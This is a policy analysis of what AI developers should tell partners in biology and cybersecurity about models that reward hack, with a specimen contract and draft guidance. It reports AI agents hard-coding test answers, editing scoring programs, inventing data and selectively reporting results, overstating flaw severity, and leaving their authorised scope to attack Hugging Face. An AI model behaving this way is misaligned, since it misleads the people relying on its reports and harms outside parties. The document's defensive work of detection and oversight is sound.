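| Claims by outsiders | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims related to its own inputs or to prohibited uses; the limit on losses does not apply to either |
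| Changes to the terms | Anthropic can usually make them on 30 days' notice |
| Trusted access | Applicants accept any additional programme terms first; Anthropic can suspend or end access, with whatever notice those terms provide |

None of these published terms requires Anthropic to tell a customer about the model's known failures. Anthropic publishes a system card for each model, but the commercial terms do not list the card among the documents that make up the agreement. A customer that relied on a reward hacking rate in the card would therefore have difficulty claiming that Anthropic had promised that rate.

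The limit on recoverable losses can be very low compared with the possible damage. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) a customer sends and $40 per million it receives. A laboratory that sent 10 billion tokens and received 1 billion in a year would pay $120,000. Where the law allows such limits, it could recover no more than that, even if a falsified screening result led it to waste millions of dollars on a drug candidate. For services that Anthropic offers as a beta or preview, the limit is $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less.

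The customer's own liability could be larger. If a patient harmed by the drug sued Anthropic, and the claim related to data the laboratory had given the model, the laboratory might have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages, with no upper limit. The exception would be a claim that arose from Anthropic's misconduct or breach of the agreement.

Software companies often disclaim responsibility in this way, and large customers can negotiate different terms. OpenAI's terms for biologists are similarly one-sided. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the customer to tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse, and to cover outsiders' claims if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary for safety or for its business. The terms do not require OpenAI to warn the customer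 about a fault in the model. If a laboratory can report a problem within a day, OpenAI should be able to give such a warning nearly as fast.

### The European duty to inform

The European Union already gives some customers a legal right to information about a model. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation for companies that build these models into their own AI systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, its size and architecture, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Under the Code of Practice, developers also agree to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

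Although a tendency to cheat is clearly a limitation, a developer could complete every item in the annex without mentioning reward hacking, because the annex does not require developers to list known failures, how often they happen or how to detect them. The duty also covers only companies that build AI systems. A vaccine maker that connected a model to its own screening software would probably be covered, but one that used the developer's finished product would not.

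Despite these gaps, Article 53 is a useful model for a guidance duty. It applies before anyone suffers harm, it requires updates, and it lets developers give customers information that they do not publish. An American legislature could adapt it as follows:

> A large frontier developer that gives an organisation access to a model for high-consequence work in biology or cybersecurity shall give the organisation written guidance on the model's known forms of reward hacking, how to detect them and how to limit the harm, and keep that guidance up to date.

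The developer needs to know which customers the requirement covers. Organisations in a trusted access programme are an obvious group to include, since the developer has already asked what they do. But an electricity company outside the programme might use an ordinary commercial model to repair its control systems, so the statute should also cover any customer that describes such work to the developer in writing and asks for guidance.

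### A specimen agreement

A statute like this would set a minimum, and a partner with some bargaining power could ask for more. The eight clauses below are a starting point. The parties should adjust the suggested numbers to fit the work.

**1. Disclosed rates**

> Before the partner starts work, the developer shall disclose the model's reward hacking rates in programming and in the partner's field, measured on the version and with the safeguards that the partner will use. The developer shall state the test conditions and margins of error. If it has not measured a rate, it shall say so.

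The clause specifies the version because a developer may sell the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. The clause's last sentence matters most in biology, where nobody has published a suitable benchmark. A partner that knows there is no figure can plan its own tests instead of assuming that a programming rate applies to proteins. Putting the figures in the contract also makes the developer answerable for them.

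**2. Acceptance tests**

> The partner may test the model on 150 of its own tasks before accepting it. The parties shall agree in writing beforehand on what counts as reward hacking. If an independent reviewer confirms reward hacking in more than three tasks, the partner may reject the model and recover its fees.

With this rule, a model that cheats on 1% of such tasks would pass about 94% of the time, and one that cheats on 5% would pass about 5% of the time. A smaller test is less fair to the developer. With 50 tasks and no cheating allowed, the worse model would pass about 8% of the time, but the better one would pass only 61% of the time. The partner should keep the tasks private so it can reuse them on the next version.

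**3. Written guidance**

> The developer shall describe each kind of reward hacking it has observed in the model, the conditions that made it more or less common, and how the partner can detect it and limit the harm. The developer shall update this guidance within 30 days of learning of a new kind.

For example, the developer might warn that the model sometimes edits a scoring program if it has permission to, and advise the partner to run the program on a separate computer. A statement that "outputs may contain errors" would not satisfy the clause. The guidance should cover cheating that the developer saw in training as well as in finished models, because the partner has no other way to learn about it.

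**4. Model changes**

> The developer shall give 60 days' notice before replacing the model or materially changing its safeguards or standing instructions. During that time, the partner may test the new version and keep using the old one. The developer may make an urgent safety change immediately but shall explain it within three days.

Models change quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks later. Zava distinguishes between notice that a model will become unavailable and time to evaluate its successor, and a partner needs both. The clause covers safeguards as well as models because a new filter can change results even when the model stays the same.

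**5. Incident notice**

> Each party shall tell the other within 72 hours of learning of reward hacking that may have seriously affected the partner's work. The developer shall also warn the partner about serious cases in similar work elsewhere, without naming the customer involved. Nothing in this agreement prevents either party from warning regulators or people at risk.

The last sentence responds to a problem in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked Anthropic to reconsider the confidentiality terms in the original agreements. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* quotes him as saying that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. The Star's *Anthropic to let partners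 share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that Anthropic told partners in May 2026 they could generally share their findings. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* cites a spokesperson as saying that the partners had originally asked for confidentiality. Both sides may therefore want secrecy when they sign, even though outsiders would benefit from a warning.

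**6. Access to logs**

> The partner may inspect the full record of the model's actions on its tasks, including any written reasoning that the developer keeps. Both parties shall keep their records for two years.

Mythos customers must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. But a laboratory may wait months to learn that a protein does not work, and by then the developer could have deleted evidence that could explain the failure. Developers may not want to hand over a model's full reasoning, because a competitor could train on it. They could instead let an independent auditor read it on the developer's premises, as Illinois will allow for its audits.

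**7. A right to stop**

> The partner may suspend its use of the model immediately if it reasonably suspects reward hacking that could cause serious harm. The partner owes no minimum fees during the suspension, and the developer shall help it return to an earlier version of the model.

Anthropic's standard terms already let a customer leave at any time, so the clause is more useful to a partner that has committed to spending a fixed amount and might otherwise keep using a suspect model to avoid wasting money. The partner also needs a way to work without the model, since an outside party may interrupt access. US export controls cut customers off from an earlier version, Mythos 5, for a period in 2026.

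**8. Liability**

> The developer shall pay for losses caused by reward hacking that it knew about and did not disclose, or would have found by doing the tests this agreement requires. The partner shall bear losses from reward hacking that the developer disclosed, if the partner did not follow reasonable guidance. The developer's liability is limited to the greater of $5 million and five times the annual fees, except for deliberate concealment.

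The clause covers failures that the required tests would have found, so a developer gains nothing by skipping those tests. Losses from a failure that nobody could reasonably have foreseen stay with whoever suffers them, and the parties can insure against them. The clause does not take away an injured outsider's right to sue either party.

### Should guidance be compulsory?

The main argument for a guidance duty is that a developer knows things about its model that a partner cannot find out. The developer has seen the model in training and across many customers' work, while the partner sees it only in its own work. If the developer tells the partner which shortcut the model favours, the partner can write a more specific instruction. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, naming the forbidden files stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from cheating, while a general warning only made it cheat less. The evaluators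 had planted the loophole and knew where it was, so guidance on ordinary work would probably help less.

One objection to requiring guidance is that partners know their fields better than developers do. A toxicologist knows better than Anthropic which screening errors could injure someone, but does not know that a model tends to tamper with a scoring program when it gets stuck. The developer should therefore describe the model's behaviour, and the partner should work out what that behaviour could do in its laboratory. A rule that required developers to write safety procedures for every customer's work would go too far and probably produce bad procedures.

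A developer could also use guidance to avoid liability, by listing every conceivable failure and then blaming the partner for whatever went wrong. American courts generally hold that a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor about a prescription drug has met its duty to warn the patient, and a developer might make the same argument about a partner's customers. The best protection is to let a developer rely on its guidance only if the guidance identified the behaviour, estimated how common it was and recommended something practical. A statute should also state that giving guidance does not in itself excuse a developer from liability to outsiders.

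Disclosing most reward hacking seems to carry a fairly small risk of helping attackers, because someone who wants to misuse a model wants it to do what they ask, and gains little from learning that it hard-codes test answers. Some details are more dangerous, such as how a model escaped from a sandbox, or which instructions bring back behaviour that training had suppressed. A dishonest employee could also use a list of undetected cheats to falsify results. Developers can publish how often their models reward hack, describe the hacks to partners in confidence, and withhold working exploits until somebody has fixed the weakness.

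The last objection is that strict terms drive suppliers away. GSA's experience partly supports this, since the agency had to abandon much of its first draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists concessions in the June version, including an exception for trade secrets in the documentation duties. Companies were still unhappy in August, but *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the major complaints from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and a requirement for "unbiased" models. Neither complaint concerns testing for failures. When GSA issued the final clause, some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

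Suppliers would probably resist the liability clause most, because it could cost them far more than the partner pays. Written guidance is much cheaper, since a developer can prepare most of it once for each model and share it with every partner in the field. A developer might still hesitate to describe its model's failures if its competitors did not describe theirs. A statute would remove that disadvantage by requiring all large developers to describe them, and it would help small laboratories that cannot negotiate contract terms.

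Legislators should therefore require developers to disclose their reward hacking rates, give partners written guidance, and notify them of incidents and model changes. They should also forbid developers to ask partners to waive these requirements. But they should leave acceptance limits and the division of losses to the parties, because the right terms depend on the work. A university group designing enzymes for laundry detergent does not need the same limit as a company testing vaccines.

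## Guidance for partners in biology

A laboratory may wait weeks or months to learn whether a model's idea works. A bad result is then only weak evidence that the model cheated, because most ideas in biology fail even when they are developed honestly. Guidance for biology partners therefore has to help them distinguish ordinary failures from those that occurred because a model invented data, picked the analysis that looked best, or tuned a design to a faulty score.

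### Invented data and selective analysis

The clearest evidence comes from machine-learning research, where automated systems have gone furthest. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from hypothesis to finished paper. Each system had to work out a hidden rule that accepted some strings of coloured shapes and rejected others. The problem was invented, so neither system could have seen it in training.

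The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score meant something had gone wrong. Each system made 20 attempts, and The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of them. Neither system had used the test answers during training. But in five attempts The AI Scientist v2 had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two attempts and did not disclose it either time.

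A second experiment tested how the systems choose which results to report. Luo and colleagues took five versions of a project and swapped their final test scores, so that the version with the worst results in development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that version before the swap, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing a version by its final test score overstates the result, because the top score may be partly luck. In a laboratory, an agent might similarly compare treated and untreated cells on 20 unrelated measurements. Even if the treatment does nothing, the agent has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that passes the usual 5% significance test, and it can report that difference without mentioning the other 19 measurements.

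*Science* covered the study on May 6, 2026, after Shah presented it at a conference on research integrity. According to Library Learning Space (2026), which reposted the start of the article, the systems were accused of making up data and of "p-hacking", or repeating an experiment and reporting only the best outcome. Kasirzadeh told the research funder Schmidt Sciences that the systems invented data just to make their performance look stronger. That explanation fits the near-perfect scores but not every case. In one of Agent Laboratory's attempts, the reason recorded in the log for using made-up data was speed, and the score, 66%, was below the 70% that an honest program could reach. The selective reporting was partly a design fault, because both systems show the final test results to the component that picks the winner. A partner can fix that by withholding those results until the analysis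 is complete.

Both systems used models that are now old, but the behaviour persists. *Beyond Execution* (Yu et al., 2026) describes research agents that shrink datasets without disclosing it and replace failed components with ones that look up the answer. A biology agent whose toxicity model would not run could similarly copy published values for related compounds and present them as predictions.

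Luo and colleagues also tested whether a Gemini model could catch these breaches as a reviewer. Half of the projects it reviewed were flawed, and the researchers had planted some of the flaws. When the model had only the finished paper, it caught 47% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 44% of the sound ones, which is close to guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 78% and wrongly flagged 30%.

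That is a strong argument for keeping logs, but it does little to justify relying on an automated reviewer to read them. If a tenth of a company's projects were flawed, more than three quarters of this reviewer's flags would be wrong. A newer model would probably do better, but the flags should still decide only which projects a person checks first.

For that person, *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical definition of fabrication as any mismatch between the methods a paper describes and what its code does, or between the reported results and those the code produces when run. An auditor can check for such mismatches without deciding what the model intended. This check would not catch the agent that reported one measurement out of 20, however, because that result would reproduce. To detect the omission, the auditor would need a record of the other 19 measurements.

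### Designs that pass a computed screen

Protein design shows why a partner needs to know the normal failure rate before it suspects cheating. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described an attempt to design small proteins that bind (attach) to a chosen target. Many medicines work by binding to a protein in the body. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, explains that GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, a specialised program chose the amino acids to build them from, and two other programs predicted which designs were worth making. OpenAI's partner Onava then made and tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) bound their targets.

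A partner with 100 designs that had passed the same screen could therefore expect about 11 to bind, though the number would typically vary by chance between 5 and 17. The choice of target matters more than chance, since 18 of the 35 successes were against one target and only 1 was against another. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each of the five targets, the success rates ranged from about 1.6% to 28%. At the lower rate, a partner that tested 100 designs would have about a one in five chance of finding no binders.

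The type of task changes the rate too, as results from two developers show.

| Developer | Task | Designs tested | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | New small proteins | 322 | 10.9% |
| OpenAI | New sequences for the binding loops of small antibodies | 182 | 70% |
| OpenAI | Redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 66% |
| Anthropic | New small proteins | 1,320 | 26.8% |

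The antibody tasks were easier because they started from proteins that already bound. The Anthropic figures date from August and come from *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026). They do not establish that Claude is the better designer, since the two companies used different targets and tools. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program, reported 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

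A protein can also bind to its target without working as intended. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on how tightly the proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic. If the partner wants a drug, probably well under 11 of its 100 designs would be useful, and nobody can yet say how many.

The 89 designs that fail are not evidence of reward hacking, because good designs are so rare that even a fairly accurate screen passes mostly bad ones. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 designs without reward hacking, of which 20 would bind, and the screen passes 90% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones. Then 18 good designs and 147 bad ones reach the laboratory, so 10.9% of those tested bind, the same as OpenAI's rate.

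The model would be reward hacking if it edited the screening program, exploited a known fault in it, or reported that designs had passed when they hadn't. A laboratory test can show which designs fail but not why. To investigate the cause, the partner can test the model's designs alongside designs from an established program that got the same computed scores for the same target. If the model's designs bind much less often, it may have learned to raise the screen's scores without improving binding. The comparison needs many designs, because with 100 from each source, 11 successes against 19 could easily be chance. Even a clear difference would only be a reason to read the logs, since a legitimate search through enough candidates will also find designs that the screen overrates.

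The risk depends partly on how much access the model has to the screen. In OpenAI's experiment, separate programs did the final filtering. In Anthropic's, Claude decided which specialised programs to install and run, so it had more opportunity to tune its designs to their scores. But two outside laboratories made and measured the proteins, and Claude could not influence their instruments. A partner that lets a model run its own screen should insist that the final designs be measured just as independently.

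### What existing guidance covers

Most biosecurity guidance for AI is about people who might misuse a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, has published a list of biology safeguards that covers only deliberate, large-scale misuse, such as making a bioweapon. The list mentions reward hacking once, as one of the difficulties in training models to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research network, each published a report on AI and biology whose main concern was also misuse.

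The May 2024 US policy on high-risk research requires researchers and their institutions to identify federally funded work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and to manage its risks. An executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace that policy. A laboratory presumably remains responsible for such work even if a model proposed it, but neither document includes guidance on checking whether the model invented the supporting data.

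Some of the Forum's safeguards would help with both problems. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which catches a model's mistake as readily as a criminal's request. The Forum notes that the law does not require this screening. It also suggests safety and security audits for automated laboratories.

Other proposals on the list could leave partners worse off. One experimental idea is to train a model on false but plausible information about dangerous procedures. Another is to give users who seem suspicious slower or poorer answers without telling them. The Forum acknowledges that both could mislead legitimate researchers. A vaccine laboratory that received such an answer could not distinguish it from invented data. Developers should therefore have to tell vetted partners whether either method is used in their version of the model.

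Testing in biology also emphasizes misuse. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio describes testing the model for dangerous capabilities with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. SecureBio researchers also led the work on *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of practical laboratory skills used to compare eight models with biologists. Every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, which involved designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot.

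ABC-Bench measures what models can do rather than how often they cheat, but one of its findings is relevant to guidance for partners. In three laboratory trials, a robot following instructions written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly each time. The model had done less well in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did not always check its work there with the simulator it had. In the laboratory, a person reported each programming error to the model until the script ran. A partner should therefore not assume that a model has used a checking tool just because it has one.

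With planted loopholes and many more attempts, SecureBio's existing tasks could also measure cheating.

### Draft guidance

Anthropic has already published something close to the guidance a biology partner needs. With its protein results, it released the prompt it had given Claude. Horsman (2026) estimates the prompt's length at 30,000 tokens in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*. The prompt covers which design tools to use, how they fail and which scores to trust. A guidance duty would require the same practical detail about how the model itself behaves.

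The draft below is for a laboratory that uses a model to analyse data or design molecules.

| Part | Draft wording | Who writes it | When to update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | "On [number] biology tasks, this model invented or replaced data in [x]% of runs and omitted unfavourable results in [y]%. This was most common when [conditions]. We have not measured [areas]." | Developer | With each new version, and within 30 days of finding a new kind of failure |
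| Data and logs | "Store instrument readings where the model can read but not change them. Keep the code, data and log of every run, including abandoned ones." | Developer explains what its software records; partner sets up the storage | When either side changes its software or instruments |
| Repetition | "Before relying on a result, ask someone who has not seen the model's conclusion to repeat the analysis from the raw data. If the result affects safety, ask a second team to repeat the experiment." | Partner's scientists | When a result fails to repeat |
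| Hidden tests | "Include coded samples whose results you already know. Do not give the model the code or the final test data." | Partner, with an outside evaluator if it lacks the expertise | After each use |
| Approval | "The model may propose orders and equipment runs. A named person must approve them after seeing the exact materials and instructions." | Head of the laboratory and its biosafety officer | When the model gains access to new equipment or suppliers |

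The first row will be mostly blank at the start because no developer has published a reward hacking rate for biology. Developers can publish this kind of figure, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Hidden tests are fairly easy to add in a laboratory because biologists already use control samples. A partner could add ten coded samples to a batch, five that bind and five that don't. A model that made up its results by guessing at random would get all ten right less than 0.1% of the time. These controls would not catch a model that read the data correctly but reported only the best designs, so the partner should also compare the number of designs in the report with the number in the instrument's record.

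Repeating a test catches laboratory errors as well as cheating. Suppose 11 of 100 designs really bind, and the test detects all of them but also gives a false positive for 2% of the others. The partner would see about 13 positives, 2 of them false. Repeating the test on only those 13 would remove nearly all the random errors for a small fraction of the original cost. Repetition would not remove a consistent fault in the method, so a second team needs to check any result that affects safety, preferably with a different kind of test.

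The logs need some structure to be usable. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a Google prototype that builds a chain of evidence for its claims as it works, along with an automated audit of the finished paper. A partner could ask for a simpler version, in which every number in a report links to the file and line of code that produced it.

Approval is the part most likely to slow the work. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to start the day by reviewing experiments and analyses that agents ran overnight. Overnight analysis carries little physical risk, but a DNA order or a robot run can waste scarce material or create a hazard before anyone reviews it. The laboratory can reduce the delay by approving routine runs in advance, with fixed materials and quantities, and requiring individual approval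 only for new ones. It should enforce the rule by withholding the passwords for supplier accounts and equipment from the agent, because the agent could ignore a written instruction.

Good laboratories already keep records, use controls and repeat important experiments, so the guidance should be short. But those habits developed for people, who rarely run hundreds of analyses in a night and cannot rewrite an instrument's records in seconds. General reminders are also easy to ignore. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped create Agent Laboratory, says that such systems already come with disclaimers that human oversight is essential at every stage, but NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* adds that researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step. Guidance is more likely to work if it names the few steps a person must check.

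Updates to the guidance will depend on partners as much as on developers, since a laboratory may be the first to discover that a model replaced missing data. Partners should send confirmed cases to the developer so it can warn other laboratories. NIST or an industry body could maintain the common template so that laboratories using models from two developers can compare what each developer measured.

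## Guidance for partners in cybersecurity

A security team can test a patch within minutes of receiving it, much faster than a laboratory can test a protein. This speed should help the team catch a model that cheats, but security tests often miss the failure that matters. An agent doing security work may also be able to harm other organisations before anyone checks its results.

### How cheating appears in defensive work

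Suppose an electricity company asks a model to fix a flaw that makes a control program crash on a certain input. The company checks the fix by rerunning that input and its usual tests. The model could pass by making the program reject that one input, much as Claude 3.7 hard-coded the answers to its tests. The program would still crash on a slightly different input.

Even extensive testing can miss a flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched the early-access programme of that name, describes a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools missed despite running the faulty line five million times. Logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave, are even harder to find. A billing program that shows customers one another's bills has a serious logic bug but may never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose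 bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. An honest model will therefore sometimes write a patch that passes every test but doesn't fix the flaw, and a partner needs the logs to distinguish this kind of mistake from cheating.

A model can also overstate what it finds. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May 2026 update on the same programme, gives review results for 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but only 1,094 (62.4%) were that severe.

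These figures give partners a baseline, though they do not establish that the model was reward hacking, since rating severity takes judgement and people get it wrong too. If a partner's software resembled the software in the sample, about 62 of every 100 severe ratings would hold up, and random variation would usually leave the number between 53 and 72. If only 30 held up after the partner began scoring the model on how many severe flaws it found, the scoring would be the first thing to investigate.

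Overstated findings do harm because repairs are slow. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteers who maintain open-source software asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A team that can make ten urgent repairs a month and chooses them by the model's ratings would use about four on findings that were not urgent.

The most dangerous failure is an agent leaving the authorised scope. In a penetration test, an organisation authorises an attack on its own systems to find their weaknesses. If the systems are well defended, the correct result may be that the agent found no way in. An agent that treats this result as a failure may try to break into a supplier's system instead. OpenAI's agents similarly turned to Hugging Face after many of them got stuck on tasks with no solution.

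### What a machine-checked proof can establish

A grader that is hard to fool can prevent some of this cheating. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Unlike a test, which tries a program on chosen inputs, a proof can cover every input of a given kind. There are about 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs just 100 bytes long, far too many to test.

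The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs many unusual inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the small programs that pass test inputs to a library. The proofs establish that each compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Such work used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

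Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a proof checker is a hard grader to fool because it is a small, verified program that rejects any invalid proof. A model can persuade a human reviewer with a plausible explanation, but it gains nothing by writing a plausible proof that is wrong.

A model could still prove something easier than what the partner wanted. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) warns against trusting an AI-written proof just because it compiles. The remedy is to keep the statements to be proved in a separate folder and use software to compare them with what the model proved. The partner, not the model, should write or approve those statements.

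Anthropic's proofs also depend on a simplified model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They do not cover larger inputs or uses of a library that the 239 entry points leave out. A proof that a program never crashes does not rule out logic bugs, so the faulty billing program could have a valid proof that it never crashes. A patch that made a library refuse every input would also satisfy the no-crash property, so the partner also has to test that the software still does its job.

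Proofs are most useful for code that reads data from untrusted sources, where a crash or memory error is often the main danger. A person still has to decide whom the software should allow to see a bill or open a circuit breaker.

### Executive Order 14409

Most partners will not have proofs for most of their software, so they will still depend on how the model tends to behave. The main federal programme for examining these models does not require anyone to measure those tendencies.

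President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

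A capability benchmark can give the same score to two models that behave very differently. Suppose both complete 80% of the tasks, but one tries to leave its authorised scope in 1 run in 1,000 and the other in 1 run in 20. The government would classify them alike, although an electricity company would face 50 times as many attempts from the second. Reward hacking can also inflate the capability score.

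The 30 days of access would also be enough to measure reward hacking. Planted-loophole tests cost only a few thousand dollars, and the order does not prevent agencies from running them. But the order provides for sharing assessments only with developers and researchers, "as appropriate". The agencies should also give trusted partners the reward hacking rate, which would reveal much less to an attacker than a list of the attacks a model can carry out.

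Other critics have focused on who sets and applies the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA does both, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Those criteria should include whether a partner can contain an agent that leaves its scope.

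The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. But developers may find it difficult to decline. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements.

### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework in early August and reviewed it with selected companies. Those companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The White House has not classified the framework, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

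The public knows about the document only through people who saw or heard about it. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Few government employees would have access to a model under review, and detailed logs would record who used it. Several parts of the administration would share the review. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that the framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Attendees could not scan or photograph the text, so companies were working largely from memory.

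The framework also excludes models whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, note that these models were less capable than the best American ones. A small utility might still choose one because it is cheap, and would then be using a model that had no federal review and whose developer owed it no guidance.

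### Extending the review to internal models

Covino and colleagues propose that the framework apply when a developer starts using a model internally, not only before a planned release. The attack on Hugging Face supports this proposal, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. The framework seems to conflict with it, because officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

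Covino and colleagues describe the change as a clarification, but it would probably require new wording. Although the order lets developers ask about models "under development", it ties the 30 days of access to the date of a planned release to trusted partners, and a model that nobody plans to release has no such date.

An earlier review would also have drawbacks. Developers train many versions of a model, and a 30-day wait for each would slow their research badly. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would attract attackers, and including unreleased models would make those systems a more valuable target.

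More capability testing alone would have helped little in July, because OpenAI already knew its models were good at cyberattacks but had not recognised what they were doing or contained them. The extension is worth making if the review measures attempts to leave the authorised scope and checks how well the developer isolates its models. It should cover only models that a developer runs widely or for long periods without supervision, and internal work should continue during the review.

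### What Project Glasswing partners were told

Project Glasswing shows what guidance a developer gave its security partners when no law required any. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, with about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and expected partners to search for flaws in their own software, test compiled programs, secure devices and run penetration tests. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet security requirements first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, many partners were also using Anthropic's model to write patches, so they needed to know how often those patches failed to fix the flaw.

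The published reporting commitments were modest. Partners would share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days. Anthropic published its update after 45 days, advising software developers to issue fixes faster and network defenders to install them sooner, require stronger logins and keep comprehensive logs. Qualifying security teams could also ask for the instructions and software that partners had used with the model.

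This advice was about flaws in software, not in the model. The severity figures came closest to guidance on the model's own failures. Partners could find reward hacking rates for impossible programming problems in the model's system card, but neither the announcement nor the update explained how to detect a superficial patch or what to do if an agent acted outside its scope.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier criticised Anthropic for withholding details and noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched. At the time of the update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism by explaining that publishing a flaw before it is patched would put users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but not to withhold how often the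 model was wrong. Garrity (2026) found that Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed flaws was not updated between May 22 and about the start of September. A statutory duty should set a schedule for such updates.

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members to the most restricted tier of its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government and normally limits it to 25 users per organisation. Applicants must attest that they control outbound network traffic. These controls could also contain an agent that goes beyond its task. In the tier below, internal security teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Most of the program's rules cover who can use Claude, but partners also need rules for the tools and systems it can use.

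### Draft guidance

The draft below is for an organisation that uses an agent to find or repair flaws in its own systems.

| Part | Draft wording | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | "On [number] security tasks, [x]% of patches passed the visible tests but left the flaw. Reviewers rejected or downgraded [y]% of severe findings. The agent tried to leave its scope in [z]% of runs. We have not measured [areas]." | Developer |
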